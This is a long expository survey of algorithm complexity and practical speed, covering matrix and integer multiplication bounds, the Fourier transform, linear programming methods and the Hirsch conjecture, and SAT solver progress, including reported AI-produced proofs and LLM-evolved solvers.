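Before November 2026, nobody had improved on the trivial lower bound of n² for matrix multiplication by more than a constant factor. Markus Bläser's bound, for example, is about 2.5n² multiplications. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes the 111-page paper that OpenAI released on 24 November. The OpenAI paper's main theorem gives a lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n ≥ 2. The bound counts only what 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026) calls non-scalar operations, which exclude additions and multiplications by constants.

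The proof assumes that some algorithm beats 9/4 by a fixed margin and uses the element distinctness problem to derive a contradiction. A sorting network can test whether the words in a list are all different, and the proof rewrites this test as a tensor network in which each node involves at most three bits. The assumed algorithm could be used to compress such a network repeatedly, reducing the amount of computation each time. But a separate theorem shows that the computation per input bit can't fall below a fixed power of the word length, even for a network that tests many lists at once and shares work between them. Enough rounds of compression would break that limit, so the assumed algorithm can't exist. The circuit bound for element distinctness that Williams and Zamir noticed after publication also comes from this theorem.

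The value 9/4 comes from the geometry of the compression. The proof assigns each tensor a number that behaves like the distance between the locations of its shared indices. In matrix multiplication, three shared indices form a triangle. The critical arrangement is a tripod with three equal arms, which gives the ratio 9/4.

OpenAI formalised in Lean the theorem that the exponent is exactly 9/4 over every field. The theorem covers programs that are fixed lists of additions, subtractions and multiplications, each counted as one step, and whose output must equal the matrix product as an algebraic identity. It leaves out division, but Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields. The formalised theorem also leaves out the bound of n^(9/4)/2 for each size n, which is only in the written proof. This omission matters more in practice, because an exponent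 alone implies nothing about any particular n.

Chen (2026), in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic Exponent*, uses the lower bound to show that a program without randomness needs on the order of n^(9/4) exact arithmetic steps to decide whether AB = C. A randomised test by Rūsiņš Freivalds takes only O(n²) steps. It picks a random list of numbers x and compares A(Bx) with Cx, which takes 3n² multiplications. If it picks each number in x at random from a million values, a wrong product passes at most one time in a million. For n = 10,000, the test takes 300 million multiplications, fewer than any arithmetic circuit needs to compute the product.

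### The headroom at n = 10,000

The schoolbook method uses 10¹² multiplications to multiply two n-by-n matrices when n = 10,000. The lower bound is n^(9/4)/2, or 5 × 10⁸, so a better algorithm could reduce the number of multiplications by at most a factor of 2,000.

For n = 10,000, Bläser's lower bound of 2.5n² had already limited the possible improvement over the schoolbook method to a factor of about 4,000, and the new theorem only halves that limit. Below n = 625, the new bound is weaker than Bläser's. The new theorem allows an improvement of at most a factor of 2n^(3/4), which grows to about 63,000 for n = 1,000,000.

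Strassen's method achieves part of that factor of 2,000. If we pad the matrices with zeros to 10,240 rows and columns, we can halve them eleven times and multiply the resulting 5-by-5 blocks in the schoolbook way. That takes about 250 billion multiplications and leaves a factor of at most about 500. Nobody knows how much of that remaining factor an algorithm could achieve. The 9/4 algorithms don't help here because their constants are so large, but no lower bound rules out a different method that needs only a billion multiplications at this size.

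The count also leaves out additions and the time spent moving numbers between memory and the processor. It does not limit programs that use the entries' binary digits.

### What real libraries use

Standard numerical libraries, such as OpenBLAS, Intel's MKL and Nvidia's cuBLAS, normally use the schoolbook method's n³ multiplications. They get their speed by working on blocks of the matrices small enough for the processor's fastest memory, so that the processor can use each number in many multiplications each time it fetches it. Strassen's extra additions are a disadvantage on this hardware. A modern processor can do a multiplication and an addition in one instruction, while adding two large blocks moves a lot of data for very little arithmetic. Many graphics processors also have dedicated circuits that multiply small blocks by the schoolbook method.

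Strassen's method can also lose accuracy. For example, the square of the matrix with rows 1 0 and 0 10¹⁰ has 1 as its top left entry. Strassen's formula computes that entry as M₁ + M₄ − M₅ + M₇, where M₁ is slightly more than 10²⁰ and M₇ is −10²⁰. Ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits, too few to hold the final 1 in M₁. Adding the terms from left to right gives −16,384, while the schoolbook method gives the correct 1. Libraries for exact arithmetic, such as arithmetic modulo a prime, have no rounding errors, and some use Strassen's method for large matrices.

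### AI searches for small matrices

The formulas in Strassen's table are small enough for a computer to search for similar ones. DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a reinforcement learning system from 2022, represents matrix multiplication as a three-dimensional table of numbers, or tensor. Each multiplication in a method corresponds to a simple tensor built from three lists of numbers, and the method is correct if these simple tensors add up to the one for matrix multiplication. As *Optimizing Matrix Multiplication* explains, adding them up is easy, so a program can quickly check any proposed method. Finding a small set that works is hard. For 4-by-4 matrices in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, AlphaTensor found a method with 47 multiplications, compared with 49 from applying Strassen's formulas twice.

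A later DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve, found a way to multiply 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. *Strassen, minus one* describes how the language model Gemini proposes changes to a program while an automatic checker keeps only methods that compute the right product. Applied recursively, the method gives an exponent of about 2.792, which is slightly better than Strassen's 2.807 but still far above what the theoretical methods achieve.

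The 3-by-3 case is still open for most number systems. A method would need 21 or fewer multiplications to beat Strassen's exponent, and the best known methods, the first of which Julian Laderman found in 1976, use 23. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026), a large collection of methods with 23 multiplications, cites a proof from October 2026 that every method needs at least 21, so only a method with exactly 21 could beat Strassen's exponent. In number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, another proof shows that the minimum is 23, so no 3-by-3 method can beat it.

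### Multiplying integers

The method taught in school for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes n² single-digit products. In 1960 Andrey Kolmogorov told a seminar in Moscow that he believed every method needs on the order of n² steps. Within about a week, Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, found a faster method.

Karatsuba splits each number into a high half and a low half. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678, he computes 12 × 56 = 672 and 34 × 78 = 2,652. He also needs the sum of 12 × 78 and 34 × 56, which he gets with one multiplication instead of two. He computes (12 + 34) × (56 + 78) = 6,164 and subtracts the two products he already has, which leaves 2,840. The answer is 672 × 10,000 + 2,840 × 100 + 2,652 = 7,006,652.

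Three half-size products replace four, and repeating the process gives n^(log₂ 3), or about n^1.585, steps. For numbers with a million digits, that's about 3 billion steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors. Strassen's algorithm, which came nine years later, uses the same idea.

In 1971 Strassen and Arnold Schönhage found a method that takes O(n log n log log n) steps and conjectured that O(n log n) was possible. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven proved this in 2019. Their algorithm is galactic, because in its published form the new technique applies only to numbers with at least 2^(1729¹²) bits. Software such as the GMP library uses the schoolbook method for short numbers, Karatsuba's method and its extensions for longer ones, and the 1971 method for very long ones.

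Until 2026, n log n looked like the natural limit for multiplying n-bit integers. OpenAI then found an algorithm that takes O(n(log n)^(1−κ)) bit operations, with κ = 2^−82. According to Computational Complexity, volunteers later verified it in Lean and raised κ to 2^−14.38, or about 0.00005. For numbers with a trillion bits, the factor (log n)^κ is about 1.0002, so even with equal constants the new algorithm would save only 0.02%. The saving would reach 50% only when log n exceeded 2^21,000. Nobody would expect 2^−14.38 to be the best possible value of κ. Gasarch contrasts this with matrix multiplication, where the new exponent was simple enough to be a plausible final answer and turned out to be the final answer.

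No one has proved a superlinear lower bound for multiplying integers with general Boolean circuits, but there isn't much room left between n and n log n. For million-bit numbers, log n is about 20, so if constant factors were equal, a better algorithm could be at most about 20 times faster than an n log n method, which is much less than the factor by which Kolmogorov's conjecture was wrong.

### The Fourier transform

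The fastest practical methods for multiplying long integers treat the digits as coefficients of polynomials and use a Fourier transform to evaluate those polynomials at many points at once. Given N numbers x₀ to x_(N−1), the transform computes N sums of the form x₀ + x₁ζ^k + x₂ζ^(2k) + …, one for each k from 0 to N − 1, where ζ is a complex number whose Nth power is 1. If the numbers are sound samples, each sum measures how strongly one frequency is present.

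Computing the sums separately takes on the order of N² steps. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, transforms the even-numbered and odd-numbered inputs separately and then combines the results. It splits each half again in the same way, which gives log₂ N levels with on the order of N steps each. For a million samples, that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion.

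In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved a matching lower bound for circuits made of linear gates, which multiply two numbers by constants of limited size and add the results. The transform magnifies volumes by a factor of N^(N/2), while a gate with constants no larger than 1 can contribute at most a factor of 2, so a circuit needs at least (N/2)·log₂ N gates. The argument fails if we divide every output by √N, because the transform then no longer magnifies volumes. Yet a circuit that can use large constants needs only N more gates to restore the original scale.

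OpenAI went below N log N in October 2026 by lowering the exponent of the logarithm from 1 to just under 1. On 24 November it released a much better circuit and a matching lower bound. Aaronson reports that the Fourier transform needs N(log N)^(1/2+o(1)) linear gates and can be computed with that many, where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as N grows.

If we ignore the o(1) and assume equal constant factors, the FFT's room for improvement is a factor of √(log N), about 4.5 for a million samples and 5.5 for a billion. The actual constants could easily cancel a gain that small. A linear gate counts as one step however many digits its constants have, so the new circuit doesn't necessarily lead to a faster program or a faster way to multiply integers.

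## Linear programming

The theoretically fastest algorithms for linear programming also rely on fast matrix multiplication. Linear programming means finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum of variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums of the same variables. Refineries use it to plan fuel blends, and grid operators use it to set the output of power stations.

Suppose a workshop has 100 planks and 80 hours of labour. A table takes two planks and one hour and earns £30, while a chair takes one plank and one hour and earns £20. If the workshop makes x tables and y chairs, the problem is to maximise 30x + 20y subject to 2x + y ≤ 100, x + y ≤ 80, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0. On a graph, the allowed plans form a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (50, 0), (20, 60) and (0, 80). Profit changes at a constant rate in any direction, so at least one corner is a best plan. The four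 corners earn £0, £1,500, £1,800 and £1,600, so the workshop should make 20 tables and 60 chairs.

Every linear program has a second linear program, called its dual, whose solution can prove that an answer is optimal. In this example, the dual solution prices planks and hours at £10 each. At those prices, the inputs for a table cost £30 and those for a chair cost £20, which is what each earns. The workshop's whole stock of planks and hours costs £1,800, so no plan can earn more than that. *Revisiting Tardos's Framework for Linear Programming* (2020) studies how to compute exact solutions to both programs by repeatedly calling an approximate solver.

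### The simplex method

George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, moves from corner to corner along the edges of the region, improving the objective each time. At (0, 0), Dantzig's original rule increases the variable that earns the most per unit, so the workshop makes tables until it runs out of planks at (50, 0). Replacing one table with two chairs then gains £10 and takes one more hour. After 30 swaps the hours run out too, at (20, 60). The only other edge from there replaces tables with chairs one for one and loses £10 each time, so the method stops. It doesn't need to check the other corners, because the region has no dents and a corner that is better than all its neighbours is the best overall.

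In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty found linear programs on which the simplex method visits every corner. A two-variable version maximises y subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and x/4 ≤ y ≤ 1 − x/4. The region is a slightly squashed square. One edge leads straight from (0, 0) to the best corner, (0, 1), but the method can also go through (1, ¼) and (1, ¾), with y increasing at every step. Adding a third variable z, with y/4 ≤ z ≤ 1 − y/4, and maximising z instead doubles the number of corners visited. The method can go through the four corners at the bottom, cross to the top and visit the four corners there in reverse order, with z increasing at every step.

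Each added variable doubles the number of corners, and Klee and Minty scaled the program so that Dantzig's rule visits every corner. With 100 variables and 200 limits, a computer that visited a billion corners a second would need about 40 trillion years, even though a single edge joins the first corner to the last.

Researchers therefore looked for better rules for choosing the next edge. Kalai (2018) recounts the discovery of randomised rules that take fewer than exponentially many steps. The exponent in their bounds grows roughly with the square root of the number of variables, so the bounds are still more than polynomial. Oliver Friedmann, Thomas Dueholm Hansen and Uri Zwick later used a connection between linear programs and games of chance to prove that some of these rules can take that long. Their lower bounds apply only to particular rules, so some other rule might always be fast.

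In practice, the simplex method usually takes a number of steps that is a small multiple of the number of constraints. Li, Guo and Han note in *Optimal pivot path of the simplex method for linear programming* (2024) that the worst case rarely occurs and that the simplex method on average beats algorithms with polynomial guarantees, especially on small problems. In 2001, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng partly explained this by proving that the method's expected running time is polynomial if a little random noise is added to the numbers in any linear program. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025) compares adding the noise to rolling a die at each street corner instead of following directions from someone who always picks the worst turn.

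Spielman and Teng's original bound for the simplex method grew as the 86th power of the number of constraints, which is far too large to explain why the method is fast. In 2006 Roman Vershynin reduced the dependence on that number to a power of its logarithm. Eleon Bach and Sophie Huiberts have since improved the dependence on the size of the noise, σ, from 1/σ^1.5 to 1/√σ. They also proved that, up to logarithmic factors, no method that walks along the edges of the feasible region can have a better dependence on σ.

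### Methods that don't follow the edges

Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time. The method looks for a point that satisfies all the limits, starting with an ellipsoid, or stretched ball, big enough to contain such a point if any exists. If the centre violates a limit, every valid point lies in one half of the ellipsoid, so the method encloses that half in a slightly smaller ellipsoid and checks the new centre. It can find the best point by adding a limit that requires a higher profit and searching again.

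With d variables, each step of the ellipsoid method shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by a factor of about e^(1/(2d)), which is only about 0.05% when d is 1,000. The method needs O(d²L) steps, where L is the number of bits needed to write down the program. Dantzig told a reporter, "I feel stupid that I didn't see it" (quoted in INFORMS, 2026). The ellipsoid method was too slow for everyday use, but Kalai considers Khachiyan's theorem the most important mathematical explanation of the simplex method's success. The theorem showed that linear programming is easy in the theoretical sense, even if a particular algorithm is slow in the worst case.

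Narendra Karmarkar's method of 1984 was both polynomial and practical. It led to today's interior-point methods, which travel through the inside of the region. They add to the objective a penalty that becomes very large near any limit, find the best point, and then gradually reduce the penalty. As the penalty shrinks, the best point traces a curve, called the central path, that leads to an optimal solution. Each iteration solves a system of linear equations to find the next step along this curve. *ArcLP* (2026) presents a solver with a proven bound of O(√n·L) iterations for n variables, but interior-point solvers typically need only a few dozen.

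When a program has hundreds of millions of entries, solving even one such system can take too much time or memory. First-order methods don't solve these systems. They only multiply the program's table of coefficients by lists of numbers, which graphics processors do quickly. The method behind Google's solver PDLP adjusts a plan and a set of prices in turn. In the workshop example, it would make more of anything that earned more than its inputs cost at current prices, then raise the price of planks if the plan used more than 100 and lower it if the plan used fewer. Restarting from an average of recent plans makes the method converge faster. The guaranteed number of iterations depends on a measure of how delicately the limits are balanced, and this measure can be enormous. The method therefore often finds a roughly correct answer quickly but may take far longer to find a precise one.

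In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song published an interior-point method whose running time depends on the exponents for multiplying square matrices and long, thin ones. For a program with n variables and about as many constraints, the exponents found in October 2026 give a running time of about n^2.25 steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The only lower bound is the time it takes to read the input, which can contain n² numbers. For n = 10,000, these bounds differ by a factor of ten, but the constants in the fast matrix methods make the n^2.25 algorithm unusable.

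Suppose that an ordinary interior-point solver takes 50 iterations of about n³ steps each. For n = 10,000, it would need about 5 × 10¹³ steps, while reading the input takes 10⁸, so a better algorithm could reduce the number of steps by at most a factor of 500,000. In most real programs, nearly all coefficients are zero, and solvers already skip the zeros, which reduces both step counts.

### How much faster solvers have become

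Running old and new software on the same computer shows how much of a speedup came from the software. Robert Bixby, a co-founder of the companies behind the solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, did this with large collections of real models in *Solving Real-World Linear Programs* (2002) and in later updates. For each model, he compared the 1988 simplex code with the fastest of three newer methods. He measured the improvement in computers separately.

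Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, also ran old and new codes on the same machine. Both studies covered integer programs too, which are linear programs with some variables restricted to whole numbers. That restriction makes them NP-hard.

| Comparison | Type of program | Period | Speedup from software | Speedup from hardware |
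|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bixby | Linear | 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 1,600 |
| Bixby | Integer | 1991–2007 | 29,000 | Not measured |
| Koch and colleagues | Linear | 2001–2020 | 9 | 20 |
| Koch and colleagues | Integer | 2001–2020 | 50 | 20 |

Software for solving linear programs got about 66% faster each year in Bixby's study, but only 12% faster in the later study by Koch and colleagues. Part of the difference is real, because fast interior-point codes and a much better version of the simplex method both arrived in the 1990s. But Koch and colleagues could calculate a speedup only for problems that the old codes could solve. They say that their averages considerably underestimate progress, because new codes solve many problems in seconds that old ones can't solve in any reasonable time. Speedups also vary widely between problems. Martin Grötschel's often-quoted example is a production planning model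 that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about one minute in 2003. He attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and 43,000 to better software.

Solvers sped up more on integer programs than on linear programs because they can save time by solving fewer linear programs as well as by solving each one faster. If the best solution to the linear program uses 2.5 trucks, for example, the solver creates one new program with at most two trucks and another with at least three, and keeps splitting. It can avoid many of these splits by adding constraints, called cutting planes, that exclude fractional solutions without excluding any whole-number ones. In Bixby's data, the largest speedup, about tenfold, came from a late-1990s release of CPLEX whose developers had gone through decades of published theory and implemented what worked.

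All these software figures combine better algorithms with better programming, such as more careful handling of tables that are mostly zeros. The 3,300-fold gain between 1988 and 2004 came mostly from improvements that don't change the exponent in any worst-case bound, so such bounds are a poor guide to practical progress.

Newer benchmarks make it harder to separate gains in software from gains in hardware. In *cuPDLP.jl*, Haihao Lu and Jinwen Yang (2023) ran PDLP's method on a graphics processor and found that it performed about as well across standard collections of linear programs as Gurobi did on an ordinary processor. With colleagues, they then solved a program with 29 million variables in about 15 minutes, while a commercial interior-point solver took about 16 hours. The new method would have gained much less on an ordinary processor, and the interior-point solver couldn't have used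 a graphics processor as effectively.

### Strongly polynomial algorithms

An algorithm is strongly polynomial if the number of arithmetic operations is polynomial in the number of variables and constraints, however many digits the numbers have. It must also keep its intermediate results to a reasonable length. Solving n linear equations by elimination meets this standard, with O(n³) operations. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers doesn't, because longer numbers need more division steps even though the input is always two numbers.

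The ellipsoid and interior-point methods depend on the number of digits because they produce better and better approximations and must continue until they can identify the best corner. If a table earned £39.9999999 instead of £30, the corners (50, 0) and (20, 60) would differ in profit by only £0.000003. More digits allow even smaller differences, which take more iterations to resolve. The simplex method compares exact corners, so its number of steps doesn't have to grow with the number of digits, but it can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

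Stephen Smale put finding a strongly polynomial algorithm ninth on his 1998 list of problems for the next century. Researchers had already solved special cases. In the 1980s, Éva Tardos showed that the number of operations need depend only on the digits of the coefficients for how much of each input a product uses, not on those of the profits or the stocks. *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2023) gives a strongly polynomial algorithm for every program with at most two nonzero coefficients in each row, or at most two in each column. This includes finding the cheapest way to send goods through a network that loses some of them on the way.

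Interior-point methods, the most successful approach, seemed unable to solve linear programs in general in strongly polynomial time. *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026) cites proofs that these methods are not strongly polynomial with the usual logarithmic penalty, and that the same is true for a much broader family of penalties. In the programs that these proofs construct, the central path bends so often that following it takes exponentially many straight moves. The paper gives strongly polynomial algorithms for classes of programs in which a path with few straight pieces is enough.

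On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm for all linear programs. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the algorithm is deterministic, meaning it makes no random choices. The proof assistant Lean has checked the key claims in OpenAI's paper. The earlier proofs about interior-point methods imply that the algorithm must do more than follow a central path.

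The algorithm removes a dependence on L that has little effect in practice. Solvers usually work with about 16 digits, and the bound on iterations for interior-point methods grows only in proportion to L, so doubling the number of digits would at most roughly double it. A strongly polynomial bound can also have a large exponent. The algorithm matters most for programs with extremely long numbers and for theorists who use linear programming as a step in other algorithms.

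*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) also lists a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best strategy in certain two-player games. In these games, both players see everything, chance decides some of the moves, and one player's gain is the other's loss. Friedmann, Hansen and Zwick had used closely related games to construct their examples on which the simplex method is slow.

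### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

On the same day, OpenAI disproved a conjecture that would have to be true for the simplex method to be fast in every case. The allowed region of a linear program is a polyhedron, or a polytope if it is bounded. Its flat sides are called facets, and its diameter is the number of edges on the shortest route between the two corners that are farthest apart. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether any polyhedron with d variables and n facets has a diameter of at most n − d. The workshop's region has two variables and four sides, so this limit is two, which is also the region's diameter.

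Hirsch's bound holds in up to three dimensions, but in 2010 Francisco Santos found a polytope that exceeds it. According to *A Curved-Path Refinement of the Kalai–Kleitman Diameter Bound* (2026), the polytope has 43 dimensions, 86 facets and a diameter of at least 44, one more than Hirsch's bound allows. Later examples exceeded the bound by about 5%. These counterexamples don't rule out the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is that a single polynomial in the number of facets and the dimension bounds the diameter of every polyhedron. Kalai ran an online collaboration in 2010 to prove or disprove this conjecture, but it did not succeed.

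OpenAI's proof constructs polytopes whose diameter grows faster than any fixed power of the number of facets, n. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the result remarkably strong because it holds even if one step can cross a whole face of the polytope, as long as the face's dimension grows more slowly than every power of n. The proof has been checked in Lean. Kalai and Daniel Kleitman had proved in 1992 that the diameter of a d-dimensional polytope is at most about n^(log₂ d), so the largest possible diameter grows only slightly faster than a polynomial.

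The disproof means that no rule for choosing edges can guarantee a polynomial number of steps. If two corners of one of these polytopes are as far apart as possible, an objective can be chosen that is highest only at the second. A simplex method that starts at the first corner then has to take at least as many steps as there are edges on the shortest route between them, even if it always chooses the best edge. In the Klee–Minty example, by contrast, a better rule could reach the best corner in one step.

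The argument applies only to algorithms that start at an arbitrary corner and stay on the edges of the original polytope. Interior-point and ellipsoid methods do neither, so the disproof is consistent with OpenAI's algorithm for linear programming. In February, Natura (2026) had shown in *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* that short routes exist if a walk can also use the directions that edges could have if the limits were tighter or looser. These directions let the walk cut through the interior. Natura pointed out that an algorithm for finding such routes would have solved Smale's problem.

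Even real simplex solvers don't always stay on the edges. They often shift the limits slightly, which can change the corners and the edges that join them, and then correct for the shift at the end. Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that simplex methods with suitable shifts run in polynomial time. The disproof therefore shows that shifting the limits makes the method faster in the worst case, which programmers had known only from experience. The disproof is unlikely to affect any practical calculation, since the smallest polytope in OpenAI's construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions.

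## Satisfiability solvers in practice

Satisfiability solvers, like simplex solvers, are usually far faster than their worst-case guarantees suggest. A solver either finds values that satisfy every clause of a formula or proves that none exist. Engineers use solvers to check that two circuits behave identically, find bugs in software and choose compatible package versions. The problem is NP-complete, yet modern solvers can handle formulas with millions of variables and clauses, as Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) note in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*.

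### From backtracking to clause learning

Until the late 1990s, most solvers that could prove a formula unsatisfiable used a 1962 backtracking search by Martin Davis, George Logemann and Donald Loveland. The solver guesses a value for one variable, then works out the consequences by unit propagation. If all but one part of a clause are false, the remaining part must be true, which may force further values in other clauses. If a clause ends up with no true part, the solver returns to its latest guess and tries the opposite value.

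João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah's solver Grasp, from 1996, introduced conflict-driven clause learning. A solver of this kind also works out why its guesses failed and adds the reason to the formula as a new clause. Consider this formula:

1. not x₃ or x₄
2. not x₁ or not x₄ or x₅
3. not x₁ or not x₄ or x₆
4. not x₅ or not x₆
5. x₂ or x₃

Suppose the solver guesses that x₁, x₂ and x₃ are true, in that order. The first two guesses force nothing. Once x₃ is true, clause 1 forces x₄ to be true, and clauses 2 and 3 then force x₅ and x₆ to be true. But clause 4 doesn't allow both x₅ and x₆ to be true, which is a conflict.

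To find the cause, the solver uses a rule called resolution, which combines "A or x" with "B or not x" to give "A or B". Clauses 2 and 4 give "not x₁ or not x₄ or not x₆", and combining this with clause 3 gives "not x₁ or not x₄". The solver adds this clause to the formula. Since the new clause doesn't contain x₂ or x₃, the solver cancels its guesses for both and keeps only its guess for x₁. The new clause then forces x₄ to be false, clause 1 forces x₃ to be false, and clause 5 forces x₂ to be true. Making x₅ false satisfies clause 4, and x₆ can have either value.

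A plain backtracking solver would only have changed x₃ to false. If it then guessed that x₄ was true, it would hit the same conflict again. In a large formula, it could repeat one conflict an enormous number of times under different guesses about unrelated variables, whereas a single learned clause prevents all the repeats.

Donald Knuth programmed backtracking and clause learning in the same style, so a comparison of his solvers mostly reflects the methods. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran the solvers on 200 test formulas with a limit of 15 minutes each. On a 2019 computer, backtracking solved 4 formulas and clause learning solved 98. When another of Knuth's programs simplified the formulas first, the counts rose to 45 and 104.

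Later solvers kept clause learning and improved the steps around it. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) trace these changes in *The SAT Museum*. Chaff, from 2001, watched two parts of each clause and checked the clause only when one of them became false, which made propagation much faster. It also gave priority to guessing variables that had appeared in recent conflicts. The winner of the 2005 SAT Competition simplified formulas before searching, and from 2009 the winners also simplified them during the search. Since 2016, leading solvers have switched between a mode suited to finding solutions and one suited to proving that none exist.

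### Old solvers on new computers

Fichte and colleagues pitted a team of old solvers on a 2019 computer against a team of modern solvers on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor. They also ran each solver on the other machine. The table shows how many of the 200 formulas each solver finished within 15 minutes.

| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
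| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The modern solvers on the old computer solved 94 formulas on average, and the old solvers on the new computer solved 80. Each group solved 124 if we count every formula that at least one of its solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware.

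Faster hardware and better solvers also made each other more useful. On the new computer, the old solvers solved an average of 27 more formulas, and the modern solvers 97 more. Gains varied among the old solvers. Siege solved 56 more formulas, but Grasp solved only three more, even though the new processor had more than six times the clock speed. Such a small gain is plausible for an exponential search, because if a formula with n variables takes 2^n steps, a sixfold speedup allows fewer than three extra variables.

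The test formulas came from contests held in 2009 and 2012, so only the developers of the modern solvers could have tuned their programs on them. On the other hand, the modern solvers were designed for modern processors. MapleSat was the best of them on the new computer and the worst on the old one. Counts of solved formulas also can't be converted into a speedup factor like those in Bixby's study of linear programming.

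Sakallah and Marques-Silva had both said that solvers had seen no major breakthrough in nearly two decades. To test this, Biere and colleagues repaired old solvers to run on current systems and compared them on identical hardware, with a time limit of 5,000 seconds per formula. *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2024) gives the results for the 400 formulas of the 2022 competition. Grasp solved 7, Chaff 47, the 2008 version of MiniSat 190 and a 2021 version of Kissat 284. All of these use clause learning, so most of the progress came after its invention.

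Biere and colleagues acknowledge an interest in the outcome, since they all organise the competition or take part in it. The choice of formulas also affects the rankings. The 2023 winner solved 272 of the 2022 formulas, fewer than any of the three previous winners, but it solved 285 of the 2023 formulas, compared with 232 for the best earlier winner. Teams submit some of the test formulas, and Biere and colleagues suspect that several teams submitted ones that favoured their own new techniques.

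### Results from 2025 and 2026

*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327 of 400 formulas and the runner-up solved 321. The winner's developers had used language models to improve an existing solver.

*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), by a team led by Nvidia researchers, describes a system in which one Claude model plans changes to a solver's code and another writes them. The system started from five 2024 solvers and tested about 70 successive versions on the 2024 formulas. Automatic checks rejected versions that crashed, gave wrong answers or became much slower. On the 2025 formulas, which the system hadn't seen, its best solver solved 347, about 4% more than the official winner. The winner solved 334 and the runner-up 331 on the same computers.

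SAtRes, a research group whose solver won the parallel track, reports in *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) that the best solver on a single processor core in 2026 solved 276 formulas within 5,000 seconds each. The formulas change every year, so this result doesn't show that solvers got worse after 2025. The SAtisfiability competition's organisers also ask each team for 20 new formulas, at least ten of which must take MiniSat more than a minute to solve but the team's own solver no more than an hour, so the test gets harder as solvers improve.

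SAtRes's parallel solver finished 300 formulas with 32 cores and 1,000 seconds per formula. It finished 301 with 800 cores and 200 seconds per formula, which allows five times as much total computation.

Green and colleagues found much larger gains by using specialised solvers instead of a single general one. They sorted nearly 32,000 formulas into 189 families by origin and had OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol write a new solver for each family. They gave the model 80% of each family's formulas and tested the solver on the rest. They compared each solver with whichever of the last four competition winners did best on that family. The specialised solvers' scores were about 12 times better on average, or 5 times better if the time to check their answers is included. These ratios aren't pure speedups, because the scores count an unsolved formula as twice the time limit.

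The improvement varied widely around the average. On one family of parity formulas, the score improved by a factor of about 323,000, but on 68 of the 189 families the specialised solver didn't beat the existing one. Green and colleagues found no new algorithms in the generated code. The solvers identified the problem a formula encoded and then applied a known method. For example, one detected formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proved them unsatisfiable by counting more rooks than rows.

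A specialised solver cost $37 on average and took an hour and a half to produce. In simulations, making one was the best choice for most families of formulas only when there were more than about 2,000 formulas to solve. The new solvers did less well inside real software, beating the existing tools in two of five systems. Still, a general solver assembled from more than a hundred early specialised solvers won the 2026 competition's category for satisfiable formulas.

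### Why a small formula can be harder than a huge one

In a formula that describes a circuit, most variables stand for wires inside the circuit. The inputs determine the values on all these wires, so a solver that guesses the inputs gets the rest by unit propagation. Most connections are local, so a conflict tends to involve a few nearby wires, and the solver learns a short clause that it can use many times. When engineers compare two versions of a circuit, the versions often agree at many internal points, which lets the solver prove in small steps that they are equivalent.

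Random formulas have no such structure. If each clause contains three variables chosen at random, the difficulty depends on the number of clauses per variable. Each clause rules out one eighth of all assignments, so a formula with few clauses has many solutions and the solver soon finds one, while a formula with many clauses produces contradictions after a few guesses. The hardest formulas lie in between, where a solver has to make many guesses before it can tell whether a branch of the search will fail. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) measured a sharp peak in the number of guesses at about 4.26 clauses per variable. Near that ratio, it can be infeasible to prove that a formula with several hundred variables has no solution.

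Cryptographic formulas also describe circuits, but these circuits are designed to defeat this kind of search. A formula for finding the 128-bit key of the cipher AES has only tens of thousands of variables, but the cipher mixes the key so thoroughly that every output bit depends on every key bit. If the solver guesses a few key bits wrong, it therefore finds no conflict until it has guessed most of the others, and the clause it then learns rules out very few other keys.

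These explanations are only partial. Fichte and colleagues remark that researchers lack a good theoretical understanding of how solvers behave in practice, and nobody can reliably predict from a formula's structure how long a solver will take.

### Proven limits on clause learning

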